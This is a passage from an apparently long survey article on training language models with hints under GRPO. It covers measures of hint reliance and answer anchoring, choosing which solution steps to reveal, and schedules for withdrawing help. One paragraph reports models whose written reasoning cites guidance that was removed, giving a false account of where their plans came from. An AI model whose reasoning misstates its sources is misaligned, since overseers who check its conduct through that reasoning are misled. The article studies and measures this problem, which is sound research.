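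The penalty changed the hints and kept reliance low during training, whereas reliance climbed steadily without it. On one geometry problem, the version without the penalty produced a 108-word hint that set up the algebra, and the learner succeeded in 38% of attempts. The full version produced an 18-word hint that only suggested a strategy, and the learner succeeded in 13%, so a developer who ranked the two hints by success would have chosen the longer one.

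Measuring reliance takes fairly little compute, because the model only scores solutions it has already written. But with the whole method, each training step took about 3.8 times as long as a GRPO step for Llama and 2.6 times as long for Qwen, mostly because of the extra hints and attempts.

### Signs of dependence in the model's writing

Xia and colleagues also noticed that introducing a hint with a phrase such as "Here is a hint to help you" made the learner rely more on the hint. The learner responded with phrases like "Given the hint", which make little sense once the hint is gone. Training can turn such phrases into a habit, which success rates don't measure.

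Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, tested a common form of supervised fine-tuning in which a model completes tasks with a skill in its prompt, and developers then train it on its own successful attempts with the skill deleted. Compared with leaving the skill in the training prompt, this raised success without the skill by 3.8 to 8.0 points. But in 12.2% to 46.0% of test attempts, the model now cited guidance that wasn't there, for instance by explaining that it would open a container "according to the provided guide". The success rate alone didn't reveal that the model's written reasoning gave a false account of where its plan came from, which matters to anyone who relies on that reasoning to check its conduct.

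Comparing probabilities with and without the skill isn't enough to find these sentences. A skill that recommends checking containers makes "I should check the container" more likely, but that is also a good plan for a model working alone. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier that uses both the difference in probability and the model's internal representation of the sentence. They also recorded the largest average difference over any four consecutive tokens, so that a short phrase would stand out in a long sentence. Another model provided the labels by reading the attempts and marking unsupported references. People agreed with it on 255 of 260 marked references. Reading 2,281 attempts this way costs about $1,200, which is why the researchers trained the classifier.

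A simpler check is to count how often a model still tries to call up a skill. In *SkillCore* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model did so in 2.6% of cases after training with the scaffolds removed, and in 44.5% after training on the same attempts with the scaffolds left in. For a 72-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.9% and 59.5%. The count leaves out mere mentions of a skill, so a model could pass the check and still cite guidance it doesn't have.

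### Dependence on a reference solution

Some training data is made by giving a model the answer and having it write reasoning that leads to it. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces measures of how much such reasoning depends on the answer. Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's content words that reappear in the reasoning, excluding words from the question and giving rare words more weight. Trajectory anchoring is how much more certain the model's prediction of each next token becomes when the model is given the answer.

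How much a model copies from an answer and how much the answer guides it can move in opposite directions. When Peng and colleagues told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, lexical anchoring fell slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2 on their scale, while trajectory anchoring rose from 47.5 to 52.5. Liu and colleagues had a similar result when they told a model not to mention its skill. The share of attempts with references that would have no source once the skill was removed rose from 38.9% to 51.9%, partly because the model began to cite the prohibition. Qu and colleagues' ban on repeating a partial solution also made their model do worse when the partial solution was absent.

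Wu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Tell*, applied three measures to 197 problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in all 64 attempts. The model received a diagnosis of a failed attempt, drawn from the reference solution, and tried to continue from a point within that attempt. In one condition it wrote freely. In the other, each token had to be one to which the model without the diagnosis gave a probability above 2%. The researchers measured:

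- copying, with lexical anchoring to the correct answer;
- the raised probability of reciting the reference, meaning how much reading the attempt reduces the model's surprise at the reference solution (probabilistic anchoring);
- leaked phrases, by searching for 12 strings such as "the hint says" and "reference answer".

If the reference solution takes an average of 2 bits per token to encode when the model has read only the question, and 1.8 bits when it has also read the attempt, probabilistic anchoring is 10%.

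| Measure | Writing freely | Restricted tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct attempts | 68.6% | 5.7% |
| Lexical anchoring | 76.5% | 42.0% |
| Probabilistic anchoring | 10.9% | 4.3% |
| Leaked phrases per attempt | 25.44 | 0.02 |

Most of the measured fall in copying occurs because the restricted model produced far fewer correct attempts, and a correct attempt has to contain the correct answer. On problems that both versions solved, lexical anchoring was almost the same, at 85.0% and 84.5%. Probabilistic anchoring still fell on these problems, from 8.4% to 5.6%, so that difference is more convincing. Even probabilistic anchoring can't prove dependence, since a model that finds the reference proof on its own will also make the reference easier to predict.

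The phrase search takes very little compute but is easy to evade. Wu and colleagues later used a stronger model to check every mention of a hint or reference in 588 solutions from their full method. That model found nine cases that the 12 strings had missed, enough to account for the whole reported rate of 0.015 per solution.

Some evidence suggests that these measures matter for later performance. Wu and colleagues' model averaged 66.8% on three mathematics competitions after fine-tuning and further reinforcement learning on the restricted solutions. A model trained on solutions written with the reference in view averaged 62.0%, about the same as one that simply continued reinforcement learning. The sets of solutions also differed in which problems they covered and how the model had searched for them, so the gain can't be attributed to lower dependence alone.

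The measures differ in cost and in what they leave out:

| Measure | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Two test runs at each check | Whether the model can use the help yet; differences on tasks it always fails or always solves |
| Hint reliance | Scoring each correct hinted solution with and without the hint | Other methods that the model would use alone; the effect of later training |
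| Lexical anchoring | A comparison of words | Guidance from the answer that leaves no shared words |
| Trajectory anchoring | Measuring next-token uncertainty with and without the answer | Whether the model could reach the answer another way |
| Probabilistic anchoring | Scoring the reference with and without the attempt | The difference between relying on the reference and finding the same solution independently |
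| Leaked phrases | A text search | Any wording not on the list |
| Reading by another model | About $1,200 for 2,281 long attempts | Dependence that the model never mentions |

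## Choosing help that can later be taken away

Developers decide which problems come with a hint and how much the hint reveals. Both choices affect how well the model later solves problems without hints.

### Why GRPO needs hints

GRPO learns from a problem only when a group of attempts contains both successes and failures. Suppose a model makes G independent attempts at a problem, each with probability p of success. The chance that all of them succeed is p^G, and the chance that all of them fail is (1−p)^G. Subtracting both from 1 gives the chance of a mixed group:

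u(p) = 1 − (1−p)^G − p^G

For groups of eight attempts, this works out as follows:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a mixed group |
|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 95% | 34% |
| 99% | 8% |

Letting the model make more attempts is an alternative to giving hints, but it takes a lot of compute. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) proves that u(p) is never larger than G × p, so one mixed group takes at least 1/p attempts on average, whatever the group size. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, that means at least 1,000 attempts, but a hint that raises its success rate to 50% cuts the number to about eight. Developers can also select training problems more carefully, but according to *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026), selection only moves attempts to problems where learning is already possible, and no selection rule helps with a problem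 that the model never solves.

Qu and colleagues tried three ways of making a model explore more on hard problems without giving it hints. They rewarded less predictable word choices, allowed larger updates towards rare successes, and rewarded groups of attempts for containing at least one success. None of these made noticeably more problems solvable, and the first two made the model's output increasingly random.

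A hint can also help too much. If it raises the success rate from 1% to 99%, the formula still gives an 8% chance of a mixed group.

A mixed group doesn't guarantee that the model will still succeed once the hint is removed, because the update makes successful attempts more likely when the hint is in the prompt. In *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, Le, Hua and Chawla (2026) trained two small models with the first half of each solution in the prompt, and tested both on the training problems with and without that half. Without it, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts fell by 27.3% for the smaller model and 10.8% for the larger one. The drop shows how far scores with hints can overstate what a model can do alone. It doesn't prove that the training failed, because half a solution makes a problem easier for any model.

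### How this differs from helping students

The cognitive load argument for helping students is that a long search for the next step burdens their working memory. GRPO has no such burden, and it reinforces a lucky success like any other. When Qu and colleagues trained a model on a single hard problem, it often got no reward until it happened to succeed once, and then it improved quickly.

A human novice can learn a great deal by reading a fully worked example, but GRPO adjusts only the probability of what the model itself writes.

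In practice, teachers and developers both give partial help with tasks slightly too hard for the learner to do alone, and both have reason to give less as the learner improves. But a student may benefit from help with a problem they could eventually solve alone, while under the formula there is no reason to help a model that already succeeds half the time.

### Giving hints only where the model fails

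Some early failures disappear without help. For example, a model may know enough to solve a problem but not yet put its answer in the required format. *Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore gave no hints during the first 15% of training. The number of problems with no correct attempts fell quickly in this period, and only problems the model still consistently failed became eligible for hints.

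Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, had a 9.2% lower average score when it got hints from the start rather than after a waiting period. Waiting periods between 10% and 40% of training all gave averages from 49.5 to 50.9, so the exact length mattered little. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly gives the model no hints on its first pass through the data, then gives hints on about 20% of examples in the second pass and 15% in the third.

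Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, separately tested two restrictions on when their NuRL method gives hints: only after ordinary GRPO had stopped improving the model, and only after every attempt at a problem had failed. The table shows the unaided scores of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a mathematics test and a test of graduate-level science.

| Hints in training | Maths | Science |
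|---|---:|---:|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 56.9 | 28.0 |
| On all problems, from the start | 53.4 | 24.8 |
| On all problems, after waiting | 53.1 | 26.6 |
| On failed problems only, from the start | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| On failed problems only, after waiting | 58.0 | 28.3 |

Only the two restrictions together did better than no hints, and their lead in science was tiny. The formula partly explains why hinting every problem lowered both scores. On a problem that the model already solves half the time, a hint can turn a mixed group into one where every attempt succeeds. Chen and colleagues also gave the hint to only seven of the eight new attempts, so that at least one was more likely to fail.

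### How much a hint should reveal

Scaf-GRPO has three tiers of hint. A knowledge hint names the concept or formula the problem needs, a planning hint outlines a strategy, and a solution hint gives a concrete step of the calculation. If the problem is to find the area of a triangle from its three sides, the knowledge hint might name Heron's formula, the planning hint might suggest finding half the perimeter first, and the solution hint might calculate it.

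The program starts with the most abstract tier and reveals each tier a little at a time. It stops as soon as the model produces a correct solution, which then replaces one of the failed attempts in the group. The group then has both correct and failed attempts, and the model trains on a solution that it wrote with as little help as possible. The program stepped in for 17.4% of training samples.

After training with the full method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.9 on seven mathematics benchmarks without hints, compared with 45.2 after ordinary GRPO. The average fell to 48.4 when training used solution hints alone, and to 47.7 when it revealed a whole tier at once. These comparisons favour small, abstract hints only slightly. Each model had one try at each problem, and most of the gap between the full method and solution hints alone comes from five more correct answers on three small competition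 sets.

Concrete hints were still useful as a fallback. Removing the solution tier lowered the average to 48.0, a larger drop than removing either abstract tier caused. Evidently, the model could not solve some problems until it had part of the calculation.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues also counted how often the model learned to solve a problem alone after solving it only with a hint. In the first 300 training steps, this happened 2,670 times with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while ordinary GRPO moved problems from complete failure to success 1,123 times. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the counts were much closer, at 483 and 434.

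In NuRL, the model writes its own hints before the hinted stage of training. Developers give it a question with the correct answer, ask it to explain why the answer is right, and then ask it to turn the explanation into a general hint that states the key knowledge without revealing the answer. Across six benchmarks, these hints raised the average scores of three small models by 0.8 to 1.8 points over ordinary GRPO. Hints written by a stronger model, o4-mini, raised them by 1.4 to 3.4 points.

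Chen and colleagues also compared four types of hint and found that the more a hint revealed, the worse the model performed without hints. General hints worked best, followed by the first quarter of a solution, then an explanation of why the answer was correct, and finally the answer itself. A model that had the answer in its prompt often learned just to repeat it, despite instructions to treat it as a reference and reason for itself. *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) likewise replaced partial answers with abstract hints and reported better results than strong existing methods.

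*Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) reports a similar problem in tutoring programs. Hints that give the exact next step help students finish their exercises but often don't teach a strategy they can use elsewhere.

### Choosing which steps to show

Developers who show a model part of a solution usually show the beginning, which may contain only routine work. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave models longer and longer excerpts of written reasoning. For 68% to 75% of problems, a longer excerpt sometimes failed where a shorter one had worked.

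*Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces PieceHint, a method that builds hints from the most important steps of a solution. A stronger model splits each solution into steps and rates each one from 1 to 5, according to how original and difficult it is and how much later steps depend on it. The hint contains up to three of the highest-rated steps, wherever they occur in the solution, and PieceHint withdraws them as training continues.

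One example is a puzzle about chickens, rabbits and geese. At night the chickens hide their heads and each goose stands on one foot, yet the number of visible feet minus the number of visible heads is the same as during the day. There are 56 feet by day, and the model must find how many heads are visible at night. The first three steps of the solution write out the two differences. The fourth sets them equal, which shows that there are as many geese as chickens. The model never solved the puzzle without a hint. It succeeded 6.2% of the time with the first three steps as a hint and 28.1% with the fourth alone.

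The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different ways of choosing steps. The table gives its average unaided score on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Steps shown in training | Average score |
|---|---:|
| No further training | 55.5 |
| First 50% of the solution | 56.5 |
| Random steps | 58.7 |
| First 25% of the solution | 60.4 |
| Highest-rated steps | 62.6 |

Selecting important steps did best, while showing half the solution gained only one point over the original model. The smaller gaps are less certain, because in a separate comparison the same researchers reported 58.8 for a method that also shows the first quarter, 1.6 points below the figure in the table. In another test, training with deliberately contradictory hints scored 50.6 on the 2024 AIME and training with the true first half of each solution scored 46.8, so showing too much may do more harm than showing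 the wrong steps.

Turning failed groups into mixed ones also can't explain much of PieceHint's gain. Fang and colleagues selected problems that the model already solved in 10% to 40% of attempts, and gave it 16 attempts at each. Even a problem with a 10% success rate would, by the formula, produce a mixed group 81% of the time without a hint. The hints may instead have changed which methods the model practised.

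The puzzle also shows why an important step isn't always one that the model can later do without. Giving the model the three highest-rated steps raised success to 43.8%, but left it with almost nothing to do except state the answer. A developer who selects steps by how much they raise success may supply the very steps that the model most needs to learn.

### Learning to reach the same point alone

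For each hard problem, Qu and colleagues' method, POPE (Privileged On-Policy Exploration), finds the shortest solution opening that works and adds it to half of the problem's training copies. If no opening works, it uses a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. Each problem keeps the same opening throughout training. The table gives unaided success rates on the hard training problems and on two 2025 mathematics competitions, the AIME and the harder HMMT.

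| Training | Hard problems, one try | Hard problems, 16 tries | AIME, one try | HMMT, one try |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard problems with POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems with POPE | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

The benefit extended unevenly to new problems. With easy problems in the mixture, POPE added 3.4 points on the HMMT but only 0.1 on the AIME.

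Qu and colleagues explain why practising with the opening can help the model work without it, even though the model never trains to write the opening itself. Their explanation uses the idea of a state, which is roughly what the model has worked out at a given point in an attempt. From some states the model can often finish the problem, but on a hard problem it almost never reaches one of these states from the beginning. The opening puts it in such a state, and practice from there teaches it how to finish. When the model works alone, it then only has to reach that state or a similar one.

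The model also has to get there without the opening, which is easier if its attempts with and without that help pass through similar states. A state here is the model's internal representation of its progress, so two attempts in different words can pass through much the same state. Models that write long chains of reasoning often check their work, return to earlier steps and start again, so after reading an opening they also practise from states closer to the original question. This would explain why one fixed opening per problem was enough.

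If the explanation is right, discouraging the model from going back over the opening should improve its work with the opening and harm its work without it. Qu and colleagues compared two instructions, one of which told the model not to go back. As predicted, the model trained with that instruction did better with the opening and worse without it.

The problems and openings were the same in both cases, so whether a model can do without a hint depends on how the model uses it as well as on what the hint contains.

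The result doesn't establish that overlapping states are the reason, because a simpler explanation predicts it too. GRPO trains only on text that the model writes. When the model restates a step from the opening, training can make it more likely to write that step in future, but a step that it uses silently stays in the prompt and isn't trained on. Either way, the experiment gives developers a reason to let a model restate steps from a hint, although copying steps that it would never write alone also raises its hint reliance.

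### Giving less credit for success that depends on the hint

In *Off-Context GRPO*, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) compared POPE with their own method, OC-GRPO, on three sizes of another model, Qwen2.5. They used 595 problems that the largest version had failed in all 64 attempts. The table gives average unaided scores on three sets of mathematics problems not used in training.

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 3 billion | 1.5 billion |
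|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GRPO without hints | 27.8 | 23.5 | 17.6 |
| POPE | 30.3 | 24.0 | 17.9 |
| OC-GRPO | 31.7 | 25.2 | 19.4 |

POPE's advantage over ordinary GRPO shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5 and 0.3 on the two smaller models. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that smaller models are less able to apply what they learn with a hint once the hint is gone. That is plausible, but they trained each of them only once per method, and a gap of half a point could be due to chance.

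OC-GRPO gives a hinted attempt less credit if the model would have been unlikely to write it without the hint. It multiplies each token's contribution to the update by the ratio of the token's probability without the hint to its probability with the hint. The ratio stays close to 1 when the model follows a light suggestion and works out the rest itself, but it is far below 1 when the model copies a solution from the prompt, so a copied success contributes little to the update.

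When the weights apply to whole attempts, an exact correction also cancels the hint's benefit on the problems that need it most. The average weight on a hinted success is p/q, where p is the success rate without the hint and q is the rate with it. If those rates are 1% and 50%, a hinted success keeps only 2% of its credit on average, and if p is zero, it keeps none. Hinted failures get an average weight of (1−p)/(1−q), or about 2 in this example, so more of the learning comes from discouraging mistakes. In practice, the method weights each token separately, so the parts of a solution that the model would have written anyway keep their credit.

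Longer hints also make the correction noisier, so Agrawal and colleagues recommend the shortest hint that produces some successes. They reached much the same rule as POPE by a different argument.

The two methods differed more on the training problems. At 3 billion parameters, the POPE model solved 6.1% of them on a single unaided try, compared with 1.3% for the OC-GRPO model. But the OC-GRPO model did better on new problems. Learning to solve the hinted problems without hints does not guarantee that a model has learned a method that works on new ones, so developers need to test both.

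Le and colleagues leave some of the help in place permanently. During training, they learn a set of numbers that captures the general effect of a hint on the model's internal activity, and they keep adding those numbers to that activity when the model works on new problems. The model no longer needs a hint in its prompt, but it still needs this adjustment.

### Which kinds of help look removable

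The results so far suggest that a model can more easily do without a hint if the hint gives just enough help to produce some successes and leaves the model most of the work. Developers also need to give hints only on problems the model fails, and have it practise without them or from points it could reach alone. The evidence for mixing in copies of the problems without hints is mostly indirect, since POPE always includes them and the changed-instruction experiment didn't vary their share.

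The evidence comes mostly from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, and from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues also included science questions in training and tested their models on date problems. Fang and colleagues found that PieceHint raised the average score on a programming benchmark to 36.8, from 31.9 with ordinary GRPO. These tasks also have checkable answers, so they don't show which hints could be removed in open-ended work such as writing or giving advice.

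Even an abstract hint may narrow what a model learns. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) compared ordinary GRPO with training that added either pseudocode (an outline of a program) or just the name of the key algorithmic idea. The models reached the same success rate on the training examples after 70 steps with pseudocode, 60 with the key idea, and 170 without hints. At that success rate, the hinted models did about as well as the unhinted one on close variants of the examples but worse on more distant ones. A developer who uses hints and stops training once the model has mastered its practice problems could therefore save time but get a model that does worse on less familiar problems.

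## When to remove hints and how fast

Developers can reduce hints on a timetable fixed before training, or wait until the model shows it can manage with fewer. They also have to decide whether the model should practise without hints some of the time while hints are still in use.

### Timetables fixed in advance

The simplest schedule changes the hint length once. In QuestA, Li and colleagues cut the hint from half of each solution to a quarter when performance stops improving, in practice after 100 steps. They also reselect the training problems for each stage, keeping those that the model solves in at most four of eight attempts with that stage's hint. Their released data has 1,853 problems with the longer hint and 10,653 with the shorter one. The run that switched to the shorter hint scored three points higher than the one that kept the longer hint, but some of that gain may have come from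 the larger set of problems.

*LANG* (2026) replaces the switch with a smooth decline in hints. It trains a model to reason in languages other than English, where correct attempts are rare at first. Each hint is a chain of reasoning in the same language, written by a teacher model. The prompt includes the whole chain at the start of training, and the share included then falls along a cosine curve to zero at a preset step. A separate switch adjusts the hints to each language's difficulty for the model.

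PieceHint removes hints according to how often each problem has come up, because a count of training steps doesn't show how much practice the model has had on any one problem. Before training, Fang and colleagues measure how often the model solves each problem. Problems it solves in at most 15% of attempts get three hints, those it solves in up to 35% get one, and easier problems get none. After every two appearances of a problem, the program deletes the lowest-rated remaining hint, so three hints are gone after six appearances, and the most important step goes last.

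The program deletes hints whether or not the model has succeeded. Fang and colleagues chose this rule for its simplicity, because tracking the model's mastery of every problem would require constant testing.

### Rules that respond to progress

SKILL0 combines a timetable with measurements. The model starts with six files of written advice about household tasks, and Lu and colleagues divide training into equal stages with a falling limit on the number of files. With N files and K stages, the limit in stage s is:

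limit = N × (K − s) / (K − 1), rounded up

Six files and three stages give limits of six, three and zero. Every ten steps in the first two stages, the program does the following:

1. It measures the helpfulness of each file.
2. It drops any file that doesn't raise the success rate.
3. It ranks the remaining files by how much they help and keeps the best ones, up to the limit.

The measurements determine which advice stays longest, but the model loses all remaining files at the start of the third stage, even if it still needs one.

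SAGE, the method in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, removes hints based on the model's success rather than on a schedule. The model first attempts a problem several times, usually eight, without a hint. If every attempt fails, it tries again with a weak hint, and the hints get stronger until at least one attempt succeeds or the model has had the strongest of the three levels. Each time the problem comes up again, the model starts without a hint, so it gets no help if even one attempt in that first group succeeds. In training with a small Llama model, the number of problems that needed hints fell over time.

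The extra attempts made training take 2.3 times as long as ordinary GRPO, while a faster version took 1.2 times as long. The faster version stores a hint level for each problem and raises it by one if fewer than 35% of the model's previous attempts were correct, but the published procedure never lowers the level. Across three models, its average maths scores were 0.4 to 1.1 points below those of the full version. It also reacts more slowly when a model starts failing, so the gap may not be due to never lowering the hint level.

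AutoScaffold, by Zhang and colleagues, leaves the decisions to a teacher model, GPT-5.5, which reviews the student model's progress every ten steps. The teacher can make up to 15 queries about success rates, individual attempts and its own past decisions. It then works out why the student is failing in each class of tasks and proposes new advice or a change in how often the advice appears.

Before new advice goes into use, the student tries a set of held-out tasks with no advice, with the current advice and with the proposed advice. The teacher sees all three success rates and decides which version to use. Advice for a class of tasks can appear in at most half of the groups of attempts. The teacher is told to start withdrawing the advice once the student succeeds more than 50% of the time without it.

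The 50% threshold comes from a calculation of how much the rewards vary within a group. They vary most when half of the attempts succeed. If s is the success rate without advice and σ is the rate with it, advice changes the variation in proportion to:

(σ − s) × (1 − σ − s)

Suppose the student succeeds 30% of the time without advice. Advice that raises the rate to 60% increases the variation, but advice that raises it to 80% reduces it. If the student already succeeds more than half the time, any improvement from advice reduces the variation. The calculation assumes that advice helps equally with every task in the class.

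The calculation also covers only what the student can learn from attempts with advice, not how much of that learning carries over to working alone. Taken alone, it implies that developers should put useful advice in every group, but Zhang and colleagues got worse results when they tested that.

### What permanent help costs

Four experiments compared keeping help in place with limiting or withdrawing it. The table gives success rates or average scores measured without help.

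| Method | Tasks | Constant help | Limited or withdrawn help | Difference |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SKILL0 | Household | 72.6 | 87.9 | 15.3 |
| AutoScaffold | Household | 86.0 | 93.9 | 7.9 |
| PieceHint | Maths | 60.8 | 62.6 | 1.8 |
| SAGE | Maths | 58.3 | 59.2 | 0.9 |

Constant help meant something different in each case. In SKILL0, the limit stayed at six files, although the program could drop unhelpful ones. In AutoScaffold, every group saw the current advice, but the teacher could rewrite it. In PieceHint, each problem kept its original hints. In SAGE, the model always received a second-level hint.

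Lu and colleagues also measured how each model's success changed when they took its advice away. Success fell by 12.3 points for the model trained with all six files throughout, and by 13.3 points for the version in the table, which could drop unhelpful files. It rose by 1.6 points for the model trained with the shrinking limit.

In another version, the limit still shrank to zero but the program chose the files at random. Success fell from 76.6% with advice to 62.9% without it, so the model had become dependent on advice even though it spent the last stage of training without any. A model trained without advice from the start reached 78.9%, better than the models with permanent or randomly chosen advice.

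In AutoScaffold, permanent advice was about as good as no advice. The student scored 86.0% when every group saw the advice, while the baseline without advice scored 86.7%, a figure Zhang and colleagues took from earlier work. With SKILL0's published advice as a fixed set, the student scored only 78.6%. The quality of the teacher's decisions also mattered. Success fell to 79.8% when new advice was used without the test on held-out tasks, and to 85.3% when the teacher saw only a fixed sample of failures.

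### Why the cost varied so much

SKILL0's loss of 12.3 points is the difference between one model's scores with and without its advice, while PieceHint's loss of 1.8 points is between two models that both work without help. The equivalent two-model comparison in SKILL0 gives the 15.3 points in the table, so the contrast with PieceHint is larger than 12.3 against 1.8.

Most of SKILL0's loss came from two types of task. The table compares the model that had a limit of six files throughout with the model that trained without advice.

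| Type of task | Constant advice, tested with it | Constant advice, tested alone | No advice in training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Heating an object | 95.2 | 25.8 | 63.6 |
| Cooling an object | 74.1 | 36.7 | 83.2 |
| Examining an object under a lamp | 69.4 | 55.9 | 67.8 |
| Moving one object | 90.4 | 90.3 | 95.7 |
| Cleaning an object | 97.0 | 100.0 | 80.1 |
| Moving two objects | 81.3 | 85.7 | 61.1 |

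The model could have learned to cool objects without advice, because the model in the last column did. Permanent advice seems to have taken the place of that learning, much as the ordinary AI tutor did for the students in Turkey.

Lu and colleagues don't explain why the model depended on the advice for heating but not on the advice for cleaning. The heating advice is a recipe that applies to every heating task: pick up the exact object, take it to the microwave, open the door and heat it. A model that always has this recipe in its prompt can succeed by following it, which may have made it dependent. But the cleaning advice is also a recipe, in which the model goes straight to the sink, and the model cleaned objects perfectly well without it, so a recipe doesn't always create dependence.

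PieceHint started from a more favourable position, because its model could already solve every training problem some of the time without hints. Problems that it solved in more than 35% of attempts never had hints, so even the version with permanent hints included some unaided practice. Each hint was also specific to one problem, so the model was never given the same hint text across a whole class of tasks.

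Starting ability can't be the whole explanation. The SAGE comparison used about 4,500 problems for which ordinary training had never produced a correct attempt, yet permanent hints lowered the score by only 0.9 points. The model wrote these hints itself, as short plans based on a reference solution, and wrote a new one each time. A model may depend less on a plan that it could nearly have written alone, or on help whose wording keeps changing. Nobody has tested these explanations by varying one factor at a time.

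The household experiments give developers good reason to avoid permanent advice that covers a whole class of tasks. The evidence against permanent hints for individual maths problems is much weaker.

### Whether smaller steps are safer

Removing a little help at a time sounds safer than removing a lot at once, and Lu and colleagues give a mathematical argument for it. Each removal changes the model's prompts and therefore the rewards it earns, which can distort the next updates. They derive a minimum number of stages that should keep the distortion acceptable:

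number of stages > 1 + (N × δ) / (ε × σ)

N is the number of advice files, δ is the most that removing one file can change the average reward, ε is the limit on the size of an update, and σ is the spread of rewards within a group. With six files and illustrative values of 0.05 for δ, 0.2 for ε and 0.5 for σ, the minimum number of stages is more than four.

In their experiment, however, the model trained in more stages did worse. With five stages, and limits of six, four, two, one and zero, it reached only 71.1% without advice, compared with 87.9% for the three-stage model. The five-stage model did about as badly with advice, at 70.3%, so its problem was poor learning rather than dependence on advice.

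The comparison doesn't isolate the size of each reduction, because adding stages also shortens each one. In a run of 180 steps, the three-stage model would have 60 steps with the full limit and 60 with no advice. The five-stage model would have 36 of each, so it would have less time to learn from the full set and less time to practise alone. The result shows that a more gradual schedule can be worse, but the shorter stages could be the reason.

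How often developers review the help also matters. The table gives unaided success on the household tasks.

| Steps between reviews | SKILL0 | AutoScaffold |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 87.5 | 90.1 |
| 10 | 87.9 | 93.9 |
| 20 | 78.1 | 90.4 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that short intervals give the teacher too little evidence, while long ones let the advice lag behind the student's progress. Ten steps worked best in both cases, but these were runs of 150 to 180 steps on household tasks, and longer training may need a different interval.

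AutoScaffold also compares adaptive hints with a fixed switch in maths. Zhang and colleagues' student model, trained on the same problems as QuestA, averaged 62.4% on five benchmarks after 350 steps. The paper compares this with 61.1% for QuestA after 1,100 steps, but Li and colleagues' own QuestA model reached 63.3% on the same benchmarks after 2,000 steps. So the adaptive method learned faster but didn't reach a higher score.

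The saving in time is smaller than the saving in steps because the reviews take time. In maths, each review took the teacher about five minutes, plus 21 minutes of testing, so the 34 reviews in a 350-step run add almost 15 hours. The teacher cost only $5.57 per run.

### Tapering and unaided practice

Developers can reduce a model's reliance on help by tapering, which means giving less help as training goes on, or by mixing, which means including attempts without help from the beginning. The two are easy to confuse, but a method can use either one, both or neither.

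| Method | Does the help taper? | Does the model practise alone from the start? |
|---|---|---|
| QuestA | Yes, to a quarter of the solution | No |
| SKILL0 | Yes, to nothing | No |
| PieceHint | Yes, to nothing | Only on problems that have no hints |
| POPE | No | Yes, on half of the copies of each problem |
| SAGE | Yes, as more problems become solvable alone | Yes, before every hint |
| AutoScaffold, household tasks | Yes, when the teacher decides | Yes, in at least half of the groups on average |

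In AutoScaffold's maths training, however, every problem started with part of its solution in the prompt. The limit of one half applied only to the general advice.

The best evidence for mixing practice with and without advice is AutoScaffold's comparison on household tasks. When Zhang and colleagues allowed advice in every group instead of at most half, success without advice fell from 93.9% to 86.0%. The teacher kept revising the advice in both cases, so adapting it didn't make up for the missing practice without advice.

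Mixing may also make tapering less necessary. As a model trained with POPE improves, it may come to solve the hinted copies every time, and those copies then stop contributing to training. The model would learn from the copies without hints instead, without anyone removing the hints.

*Teach to Learn* (2026) describes a case where this doesn't happen. Its method, HATCH, always starts with unaided attempts. If they all fail, the model reads the reference solution, writes several hints and tries again with each one. It trains on both the unaided and the hinted attempts. Because only problems that the model can't yet solve get hints, the hinted groups keep producing a mixture of successes and failures, and they keep influencing training until late in the run.

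The researchers compared the updates from hinted and unaided attempts in an 8-billion-parameter model. The hinted attempts had at least as much influence, but the two updates often pointed in nearly unrelated directions, so getting better with hints did little for the model's ability to work alone. With several hints per failed problem, unaided accuracy rose faster at first but later declined. With one hint, it rose more slowly but kept improving.

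HATCH therefore reduces the weight of hinted attempts as more problems start to produce a mixture of results without help. The weight depends on the share of problems on which every unaided attempt fails and the share with mixed results:

weight = κ × [all fail / (all fail + mixed)]^γ

The program averages both shares over recent steps and keeps the weight between 0 and 1. The setting κ controls the overall strength of the hinted attempts, and γ controls how sharply their weight falls. With both settings at 1, the weight is about 0.67 if 60% of problems always fail and 30% are mixed. If those shares later become 10% and 60%, the weight is about 0.14.

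*Teach to Learn* also compared this rule, which is based on the model's results, with a constant weight and with a weight that fell on a preset schedule. The results-based rule did best, and reducing the weight too fast or too slowly did harm. Since the model practised alone in every version, the result suggests that tapering can help even when mixing is already in place.

This seems to be the closest anyone has come to a direct comparison. It shows the effect of adding tapering to mixing, but not which of the two matters more. Finding that out would take four runs with the same model and hints: constant help, tapering alone, mixing alone, and both together. Until someone does this, mixing is the safer choice for a developer who can use only one, because a schedule that removes help at the wrong time can leave the model with nothing to learn from.

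### Bringing help back

Fixed timetables are based on the assumption that a model needs less help as training goes on. AutoScaffold's teacher didn't follow one, and its decisions in one household run fall into three stages.

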